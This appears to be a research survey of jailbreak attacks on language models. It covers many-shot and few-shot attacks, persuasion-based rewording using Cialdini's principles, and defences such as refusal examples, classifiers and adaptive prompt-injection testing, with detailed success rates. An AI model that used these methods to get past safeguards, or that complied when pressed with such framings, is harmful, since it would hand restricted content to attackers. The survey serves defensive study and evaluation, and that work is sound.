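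The 96% success rate required few-shot examples, forged special tokens and a search tailored to the target, so it would be misleading to attribute it to either few-shot or special-token attacks alone. Two papers could both report a "few-shot" success rate on Llama-2, one near zero and one near 100%, and the difference might have very little to do with how well the model resists examples.

Zheng and colleagues tested the marker and the search on GPT-4, separately and together. The model's own template was secret, so they tried markers from open models and kept one that worked well. With one demonstration, the success rate was 40% with neither addition, 60% with the marker, 64% with the search and 84% with both. They also used a modified prompt template for this test, so even the 40% may not be due to the demonstration alone.

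Several defences did little against the full method. A filter that looks for improbable text did not catch it because the demonstrations are mostly ordinary prose. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in the prompt, held the two-shot version's success rate to 10% or less, but the eight-shot version still succeeded on at least 86% of goals. A classifier that screened the model's output did not stop the attack once Zheng and colleagues adapted the demonstrations to get past the classifier as well.

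### When more examples do not help

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) found exceptions, in open models with seven to nine billion parameters, to the power law's prediction that more shots always help the attacker, if only slightly. The paper counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, as judged by a safety classifier. Ordinary many-shot prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 3% of the 520 AdvBench goals with eight shots, 32% with 32, 45% with 64 and 42% with 128. The success rate against GLM-4-9B was 34% with eight shots and stayed near that level up to 128.

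Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Small models may accept long inputs without making good use of them. Developers also already knew about many-shot jailbreaking when they released these models, and may have trained against it at particular lengths, which could make a model more resistant at 128 shots than at 64. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

PANDAS makes three changes to the many-shot prompt. The first adds approving remarks from the user between the invented exchanges. The second shows the invented assistant refusing at first, then complying after a correction. The third replaces uniform sampling of topics with a mix optimised for the subject of the goal. Together they raised the 64-shot success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 74%, but the rate again fell at 128 shots, to 58%.

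The comparison somewhat favours PANDAS, because Ma and colleagues tried four ways of placing the added remarks and refusals and reported whichever gave the highest success rate, while ordinary many-shot prompts had no placements to choose from. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap is large and each of the three changes helped on its own.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether the examples matter much. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful goals. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, they used sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples that all had the same total length. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length. It typically rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose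 again near the maximum length.

The content of the examples had little effect. Harmless questions and answers, one example repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless filler text worked as well as harmful examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers often worked better. Kim and colleagues conclude that long contexts weaken safety behaviour regardless of their content.

However, these comparisons all used prompts that began by instructing the model to adopt a malicious role. With a safe instruction instead, the models resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler was therefore making another jailbreak more effective, and the results do not show that it would have the same effect by itself at shorter lengths.

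Kim and colleagues also disagree with Anil and colleagues about whether varied examples work better, since they found that examples on a single topic did about as well as a mixture. They suggest the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. If novelty matters, attackers would have to keep producing new harmful material, which is harder than reusing public examples.

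A further experiment by Kim and colleagues may reconcile the two studies. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B before it was trained to follow instructions or refuse. Only harmful examples made it more likely to comply, as in-context learning would predict. The finished model showed the reverse, resisting harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 specifically against many-shot attacks, which may have taught the model to recognise harmful examples without fixing its weakness with long prompts.

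### Defences

Anthropic notes that the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking is to shorten the context window, but that this would also remove a feature that users value. Most other proposed defenses change the prompt or the model's training.

Wei and colleagues tried to counter the attack with In-Context Defense, which places one or two example refusals of harmful requests before the user's message. Two refusals reduced the success rate of a one-shot attack on Vicuna from 8% to 1%, but a ten-shot attack still succeeded 56% of the time, down from 87%. When Anil and colleagues tested the defence against a 205-shot attack, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%.

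Refusal examples can also make an attack more successful. Ma and colleagues tested two versions of the defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The version with refusals from their own dataset raised the success rate of eight-shot PANDAS prompts on 50 goals from 18% to 32%. A refusal followed by many compliant answers looks much like the corrected refusals that PANDAS inserts.

Warning the model worked much better. When Anil and colleagues added text before and after the prompt that cautioned the model against jailbreaks, the success rate of the 205-shot attack fell from 61% to 2%. They did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use or report an adaptive attack against it.

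Ackerman and Panickssery also tested training as a defense and got a different result from the earlier study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal, including some that used imitation role labels instead of the real markers. Others were normal conversations and harmless number puzzles, intended to preserve the model's other abilities.

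This training flattened the curve as well as raising it. With 48 shots on one set of harmful questions, two judge models rated 54% and 56% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. On a set designed to elicit insults, the figures rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the imitation labels in their training data.

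Removing the real role markers from user input, which forces the attacker to use imitation labels, was also effective. On the harmful questions, this alone raised the share of appropriate replies to 99%. But the original model remained much more vulnerable to the insult attack, with only 27% or 46% of replies appropriate, depending on the judge. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to interpret the imitation labels, in which case a larger model might gain less from the defence.

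The fine-tuned model learned from new examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests, but judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations. The more serious limitation is that the tests stopped at 8,192 tokens. On one dataset the slope remained downward, and the researchers projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or roughly 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept prompts far longer than that.

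Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put the safety example at the other end of the prompt, after the attacker's request. They started from the idea that harmful examples act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. In two small open models, they tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as they added harmful examples. With one example, the activations lay among those for other harmful requests. The activations moved steadily with two, four and eight examples, and with 16 they lay on the side of harmless requests.

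Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by repeated small steps, each of which makes the training examples more probable. Chen and colleagues argue that examples in the prompt have approximately the same effect on activations:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇L

ΔZ is the shift in the activations for the request, η is the step size, and the sum runs over all N examples. L measures how improbable each harmful answer is under the model, and the two gradients (∇) describe how L and the activations change with the parameters.

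This is more of an interpretation than a proof, because the derivation assumes that the examples act like a fine-tuning step and then derives that step's effect. The formula also averages over the examples, so with a fixed η it does not explain why the shift should grow as N increases. A shift in activations is also not the same as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues saw the activations cross over at 16 examples in two models, one of which was Llama-3.1-8B. When Ma and colleagues tested ordinary 16-shot prompts on that model, the prompts succeeded on only 16% of AdvBench goals.

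The defence adds one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal after the user's request. Chen and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and other conversational attacks on open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little loss of general ability. They explain that the refusal moves the activations for the user's request back towards the harmful region. But these models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request. The example presumably affects the start of the reply instead, and at that point it is also the most recent pattern in the prompt.

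### Results on newer models

Plain examples seem to work much less well against some recent models. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026 for the security firm Adversa AI. Examples in the usual question-and-answer format never succeeded, but the same content succeeded in 58% of attempts when the researchers presented it as an abstract exercise in which a harmful answer completed the pattern. They think safety training has taught the model to resist the question-and-answer format but not its tendency to continue patterns.

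That comparison used only five goals, with ten attempts at each. Polyakov and Kuznetsov chose the best settings on those five goals and reached 100% success on them, but only 24% on HarmBench goals, where direct requests got 0%. The 24% figure is the better guide to how the attack would do on new requests. The question-and-answer prompts contained only a handful of examples, so their failure does not show that prompts with hundreds of examples would fail.

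Newer OpenAI models were not always more resistant than older ones. Six of the ten models in the survey never complied, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other four, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, complied roughly 2% to 15% of the time.

### What the attacker needs

The longest attacks need a large context window, and the attacker must pay for tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. Shorter attacks avoid both requirements but usually need something else, such as a search or an unusual format.

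Attackers also need a source of examples. Researchers have mostly generated them with models that lack refusal training, which anyone can download. Attackers who want dangerous knowledge have a harder problem, because they cannot write realistic examples of what they don't yet know. The topic experiments by Anil and colleagues suggest that varied examples from other areas can work instead, although the experiments did not cover specialised weapons knowledge.

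Zheng and colleagues' search requires the probabilities that the target model assigns to its output tokens. Open models provide these, as did the GPT-4 interface the researchers used, but many services do not. Without them, an attacker could still use randomly chosen examples, but would succeed considerably less often against the more resistant models.

The standard many-shot attack requires the attacker to invent earlier turns of the conversation. Programming interfaces often allow this, but Anil and colleagues point out that consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not. An attacker can instead write the whole fictitious dialogue inside one message with different labels. When Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0, changing the labels shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope, and the altered prompts seemed to work slightly better than the originals. The attack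 on GPT-5.4 also fitted into a single user message and needed no invented turns.

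## How do persuasion-based jailbreaks work?

A persuasion-based jailbreak gives the model a reason to answer a harmful request. The attacker rewords the request using techniques that people use to persuade each other, such as citing an authority, presenting evidence or offering a favour. The prompt looks like an ordinary message and needs no forged markers or invented exchanges.

A persuasive prompt is in plain language and usually addresses the model as itself, perhaps with a claim that the answer will help prevent accidents. In role-play, the attacker instead gives the model a character or sets the conversation inside a story, so that a harmful answer seems to belong to the fiction. Disguise hides the wording of the request, for example in a cipher or a rare language.

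Many attacks mix these methods. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) argues that existing systems wrap their prompts in scenarios without testing the scenarios as a separate mechanism. If a prompt tells a story and also cites an expert, either could explain its success.

### Forty ways to reword a request

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the founding study, collects 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. It groups them into broad strategies (13 by its count, although its table lists 15). The information-based strategy includes logical appeals and evidence, and the credibility-based strategy includes expert endorsements. Commitment-based techniques include foot-in-the-door, which follows a small request with a larger one. The paper classes nine techniques as unethical, including threats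 and false promises.

The researchers call the reworded requests persuasive adversarial prompts. Language models with safety training often refused to write them, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it. They gave it 120 examples, three for each technique, all versions of a single harmful request. The resulting paraphraser could apply any named technique to requests on other subjects.

In the first experiment, it rewrote 42 harmful requests, three from each of 14 risk categories. It produced 20 versions for every combination of request and technique, or 33,600 prompts in total. The target was another copy of GPT-3.5, which blocked the plain requests. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

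Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the best techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk categories. Threats did poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity were the easiest to get through, while those involving hate, harassment or violence were harder. The best technique also varied by subject, so a developer could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

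### What the 92% figure counts

Zeng and colleagues are best known for a success rate of at least 92% on three models. To get this result, they retrained the paraphraser on 230 prompts that had already worked, then used it on 50 AdvBench requests. They tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge reported a success. They counted a pass through all 40 techniques as one trial and allowed ten trials, so an attack could use up to 400 prompts on a single request before it counted as a failure.

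On this basis, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the figures were 68%, 86% and 88%. Against two Claude models from 2023, the attack succeeded on none of the requests in three trials. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain this, but they did not test it.

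They also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence, because after three trials GPT-4 had complied with 88% of requests and GPT-3.5 with 86%, a difference of one request out of 50.

Persuasion beat every other attack in the comparison on Llama-2 and GPT-4, and tied with Zou and colleagues' token strings on GPT-3.5. The next most successful attack on GPT-4 was PAIR, with a 54% success rate. PAIR uses a second model to revise the prompt repeatedly, often settling on role-play.

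### Which principles work on which models

Two studies in 2025 built on this work. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 40 techniques with seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, commitment (people try to stay consistent with what they have said or done), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (people do what others do) and unity (shared identity). An uncensored model rewrote each of the 520 AdvBench requests once for each principle. The attack on a request counted as successful if any of its seven versions succeeded.

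| Model | Plain request | Any of seven rewrites | Strongest principle | Weakest principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama-2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama-3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | Scarcity | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | Authority | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | Unity | Reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | Authority | Reciprocity |

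Noughabi and colleagues call each model's ranking its "persuasive fingerprint". Scarcity ranked first on three models but sixth out of seven on Phi-4. It is hard to know how much of these rankings is due to the models themselves, because one rewriter produced every prompt and may have written some kinds of appeal better than others.

The gain over plain requests also comes partly from the number of attempts, since the attacker had seven tries with persuasion and one without. The study's comparison suggests that varying the principle added little, because logical appeal, a single technique taken from Zeng and colleagues, did better than all seven principles together on four of the six models.

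Many of the successful attacks may have produced replies with little content. The success rate against Llama-3 more than doubled, but the average StrongREJECT score of its replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.019 to 0.079.

Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, refined the prompts over several rounds. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five of the most effective techniques and had it rewrite 50 AdvBench requests. They then tested the prompts on five models and combined the success rates into one score, with more weight for the models that were harder to attack. They gave GPT-3.5 this score before the next round. The success rate against GPT-4 rose from 64% in the first round to 90% in the fourth, when the rates for the five models ranged from 68% to 90%.

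Ke and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the prompts were drifting away from the original requests and the replies were becoming irrelevant. They had to screen out the drifted prompts by hand. Their judge was a keyword rule, so it would have counted a helpful answer to a harmless question as a success. Some of the rise in success rate over the four rounds could therefore come from easier questions.

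### Experiments with matched controls

Rewording a request to make it persuasive also changes its length, tone and vocabulary. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues, 2025) therefore paired every persuasive prompt with a matching control. In the authority pair, both prompts made the same request and included an assurance that the model would help. The assurance came from a famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and from someone who knew nothing about AI in the control.

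They tested GPT-4o mini on two requests, one for an insult and one for instructions for making lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of seven principles, two requests and two versions (control and persuasion), for a total of 28,000. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the controls and 72.0% with persuasion. When they tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell from 39 percentage points to 28. The effect was smaller in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o. In 22 of 49 comparisons, the model either always complied with the control or never complied at all, and in the rest persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

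In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that reason before they answer. They tested requests to synthesise six regulated substances. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

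The researchers chose substances that the models explained only some of the time, which makes an effect easier to detect, so these rates are not typical of drug requests in general. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the rates include partial compliance, such as an answer with some of the chemical steps but no exact measurements.

The table compares the lidocaine request in the first experiment with the six substances in the second.

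| Principle | GPT-4o mini, control | GPT-4o mini, persuasion | Newer models, control | Newer models, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 0.7% | 100.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 99.9% | 99.6% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 85.4% | 92.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 47.9% | 77.0% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 1.0% | 17.5% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 29.6% | 54.2% | 23% | 45% |

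Incidental wording evidently affected GPT-4o mini's compliance as much as any of the seven persuasion principles. The control prompts were supposed to contain no persuasion, yet compliance with the same lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% when a friendly preamble praised humanity in general.

The controls also complicate the result for newer models. In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question. If the same was true for all six substances, the bare question worked 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The experiment shows that adding a social cue to a given prompt raises compliance, but not that an attacker would always gain by using one.

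Commitment had the largest effect in both experiments, but this may be due to ordinary in-context learning rather than a tendency towards consistency. The user first asks for something similar but harmless, and the model complies. That earlier answer is also an example of compliance in the prompt, much like a shot in a few-shot jailbreak. The control had no earlier exchange, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

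### Persuasion over several turns

Most of these studies used a single message, whereas people usually persuade each other over a longer exchange. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model spend five turns pressing another to write an essay against an established fact. The six topics included creationism, climate denial and Holocaust denial. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each served as both attacker and target, and each pairing had ten conversations per topic.

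Opus wrote such an essay in 51% of the conversations where it was the target, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. The topic made an even larger difference than the model. Against Opus, the attacking models succeeded every time on creationism and never on Holocaust denial. They also invented some arguments that were not in their instructions, such as the claim that other AI systems routinely handle the same request.

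The success rates overstate the effect of persuasion. Opus wrote the essay in 17% of its first replies, before the attacker applied any further pressure. The attackers also had instructions to rewrite the task as a fictional character's monologue after two or three refusals, so some of the later successes were due to role-play.

Some of the failures are misleading too. When Qwen was the attacker, it always refused to ask for the Holocaust essay, so its zeros on that topic don't measure the targets' resistance. The Grok and Opus attackers usually did ask, and none of the three targets wrote an essay on that topic for them.

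Newer safety training seems to help more than larger size. When Nogueira and colleagues targeted the older Qwen2.5-7B, every attacker's success rate averaged at least 78% across the topics. Replacing Qwen3.5-397B with a model a hundredth of its size from the same generation raised the rates by no more than nine percentage points.

### Why might it work?

Meincke and colleagues think models pick up human social habits from text. In books and online conversations, people often defer to experts and return favours, so mentioning an expert may make a model more likely to comply. Training on human feedback could strengthen the habit, because raters tend to reward polite, cooperative replies. Meincke and colleagues call this explanation speculation on their page for the first study.

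A different explanation is that persuasion makes the request look legitimate. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) explains Zeng and colleagues' results this way, and argues that the framing changes how the model interprets a request as well as how the request is worded. The model would then comply because it misjudged the request's purpose, which doesn't require anything like deference.

The rewriting may also change what the user is asking for. One of Zeng and colleagues' prompts turned a request about homemade explosives into a plea for a high-level account of the chemistry. A model that answers the rewritten prompt has not necessarily complied with the original request.

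The matched controls help separate these explanations. Meincke and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the text around it, so a milder request cannot explain their results. That explanation remains a serious possibility for Ke and colleagues, because their prompts drifted from the original request and their judge could not detect the drift. It is less of a concern for Zeng and colleagues, whose judge compared each reply with the original request, although their results depend on how well it did so.

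It is harder to tell whether persuasion works through social habit or apparent legitimacy. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests for one steroid's synthesis rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt said the person asking was the model's sister instead of a stranger. A sister has no better reason than a stranger to want the recipe, which favours social habit as the explanation. But a stranger who walks up and asks for a recipe is suspicious, so the stranger prompt, the control, may have lowered compliance.

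Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, gave a more direct comparison in an interview with Dolan. They said that a model was more likely to comply if the prompt mentioned a survey of people who thought it should, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. We would expect this if the model had learned its habits from human text. However, they gave no figures, and a model might also reasonably treat a survey of AIs as poor evidence.

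*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. Pushing the activations along the first direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the second tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

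Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. They also built a detector that uses the harmfulness signal, and in their conference slides they describe it as especially good at catching persuasion jailbreaks compared with a fine-tuned safety model. This is evidence against the idea that persuasion works mainly by making requests look harmless, but it is not decisive, because a detector can do well overall and still miss many of the prompts that succeed.

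Tone might also matter apart from any social meaning. A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, analysed activations in six models. Even along a direction extracted from matched pairs of harmful and harmless commands, phrasing accounted for about 61% of the variation and content for less than 1%. This is minor evidence, but it would fit the wide range of results from Meincke and colleagues' control prompts.

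Newer models sometimes recognise persuasion. In the 2026 experiment, one model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to butter it up. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make some of their cues less obvious, for example by placing a deadline in a long list of dull technical details. *PsychJail* (2026) connects persuasion attacks with the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer psychology in which people who recognise a persuasion attempt reinterpret the message. A model could have learned this reaction from human text too, or developers could have trained it to refuse such prompts. The experiments so far do not distinguish between these explanations.

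### What the attacker needs, and what filters miss

The attacker needs only ordinary chat access, not the model's parameters, chat template or token probabilities, and can write the prompts by hand. Zeng and colleagues doubt that untrained people could do this well on a large scale, so they withheld their paraphraser. But an attacker can use an uncensored open model instead, as Noughabi and colleagues did.

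Filters for odd-looking text are little use here. They usually measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, ..., tᵢ₋₁))

where tᵢ is the i-th token. A perplexity of 24 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 24 equally likely tokens. Noughabi and colleagues used the older model GPT-2 to measure several attacks. Prompts with token strings of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced averaged 15,896, while the persuasive prompts averaged 23.6. Even plain requests with a short affirmative phrase at the end scored higher, at 52.5. A filter strict enough to stop the persuasive prompts would block a great many normal messages.

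For this reason, Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests and tried other defences against the ten-trial attack. Methods that drop, insert or swap parts of the prompt left the attack's success rate against GPT-4 at 80% or more. Paraphrasing the prompt did better but still left the rate at 60%, because an argument usually survives the rewording that can destroy a string of nonsense.

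A system prompt telling GPT-4 that it was not easily persuaded reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 38%, with little loss on MT-Bench. The most effective defence was a separate model fine-tuned to summarise each message as its core request. GPT-4 then received something close to the plain request and usually refused, so the success rate fell to 2%. But the summaries also lost details that ordinary users needed, and the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.97 to 6.65. The researchers trained the summariser on prompts from their own paraphraser and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

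A detector can instead look for persuasion. *TRACE* (2026) labels 11 kinds of manipulation in a conversation, including false claims of authority, emotional pressure and research used as a pretext. These cues also occur in honest messages, such as when a doctor mentions their profession or someone describes a real emergency. The detector therefore has to set out and score both a benign and an adversarial reading of the conversation before it decides how likely a jailbreak is.

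## What does a test with one known attack show about a model's security?

A test with one known attack can show that a model has a particular weakness, and often what causes it. It is much weaker evidence about the model's security in general, because an attacker whose first method fails can try another.

### What narrow tests are good for

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence to show that it can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A test with one known attack can therefore refute a claim of security but cannot establish one.

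Narrow tests are also good for finding causes, because a researcher can change one part of an attack and keep the rest fixed. MetaBreak did this by replacing special tokens with random ordinary ones. A benchmark that mixes dozens of attacks can't isolate a cause this way because it varies many things at once.

The reason an attack succeeds determines the repair. MetaBreak and the persuasion attack in the same tests had similar success rates, but removing special tokens from user input helps only against MetaBreak, because persuasive prompts contain none. A developer who saw only the average of the two rates, about 59%, would not know that the models needed two different repairs.

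*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found further evidence that jailbreaks differ inside the model. The researchers trained probes on the activations from nine of ten successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth attack averaged under 70% in most cases and was often worse than random guessing. A defence built from known attacks may therefore miss a new one.

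A defence can also work on one model and fail on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the user's prompt cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it, although that result is provisional and comes from a rule-based judge.

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, shows how a developer can use narrow tests. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output filter countered known attacks such as many-shot jailbreaking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found two kinds of attack that got past both filters because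 neither filter saw the whole exchange. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. This is encouraging but not conclusive. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the difference could easily be chance.

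A fixed set of attacks is also useful for checking that a patch still holds. Cunningham and colleagues kept about 7,000 exchanges from human testers and used them to compare classifier designs. They left out testers whose exchanges had gone into training, so that a classifier could not do well by having seen the same person's attacks. The best version of one low-compute classifier let through about 1.4%. Because the inputs are the same every time, any change in the result comes from the design. Human testers can't provide this consistency because they learn from one round to the next.

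### Why a failed attack shows so little

Suppose an attacker can choose any attack a from a set A, and let S(a) be the share of goals that attack a reaches. If a researcher tests only one of these attacks, a₁, then

share of goals the attacker can reach ≥ max S(a) ≥ S(a₁)

where the maximum is over all attacks in A. If S(a₁) is 90%, the model is at least that vulnerable. If S(a₁) is zero, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 100%. A developer who has trained a model to resist a₁ should be especially wary of a zero, because the training may have lowered S(a₁) without affecting the other attacks.

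Researchers who work on image classifiers learned this over several years. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. An attacker with white-box access can find one by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changing the pixels to increase that error.

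Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading conference in 2018, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable derivative, so the standard attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The researchers estimated the missing gradients in other ways and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

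They also listed signs that a test has failed to measure a defence properly. If an attacker may change a picture without limit, any classifier should fail, so an attack that doesn't reach 100% success is not working correctly. Something is also wrong if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

Adaptive tests soon became standard, but they were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the newer defences they studied, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive test by their own designers. Designers often mistakenly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried, but no single strategy would have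 worked on all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated minimum test of an image classifier's robustness. It combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses random search. Their settings are fixed, but unlike a list of old jailbreak prompts, the attacks search for new alterations against each classifier. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

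AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, reduced the accuracy of 48 of 49 classifiers from published papers below what the papers had reported under attack. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One classifier had 89% accuracy against one of the four attacks and 0% against another. A second classifier had 20% accuracy under the most damaging single attack but 18.5% under all four combined, because different attacks caused it to misclassify different images.

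Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. By 2022, a public leaderboard had used it to compare more than 120 defences (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). The leaderboard also lists each defence's lowest known accuracy under any attack, to cover cases where a tailored attack is more effective than AutoAttack.

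A few defences have survived this scrutiny, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises their limits after more than a decade of research. Training on adversarial examples still works, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. Methods with mathematical guarantees usually cover only very small changes to an image and need a lot of computation.

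### "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) argued that language model researchers had forgotten these lessons. They tested most new defences against either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic search that used little compute. The paper's team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew each defence and could adapt to it.

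Only two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. The defences fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four use a separate filter to detect attacks.
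- Two rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have, such as a secret key that the model must repeat.

The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. In each, the attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. One method used gradients, another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, and a third had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts. The fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

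Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Two of the 12 were jailbreak defences, which they tested on HarmBench goals. RPO adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model to disrupt its own harmful processing. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

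The table compares static and adaptive attacks more closely, using prompt-injection results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. The static attack comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is the search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 mini, static | GPT-5 mini, adaptive |
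|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

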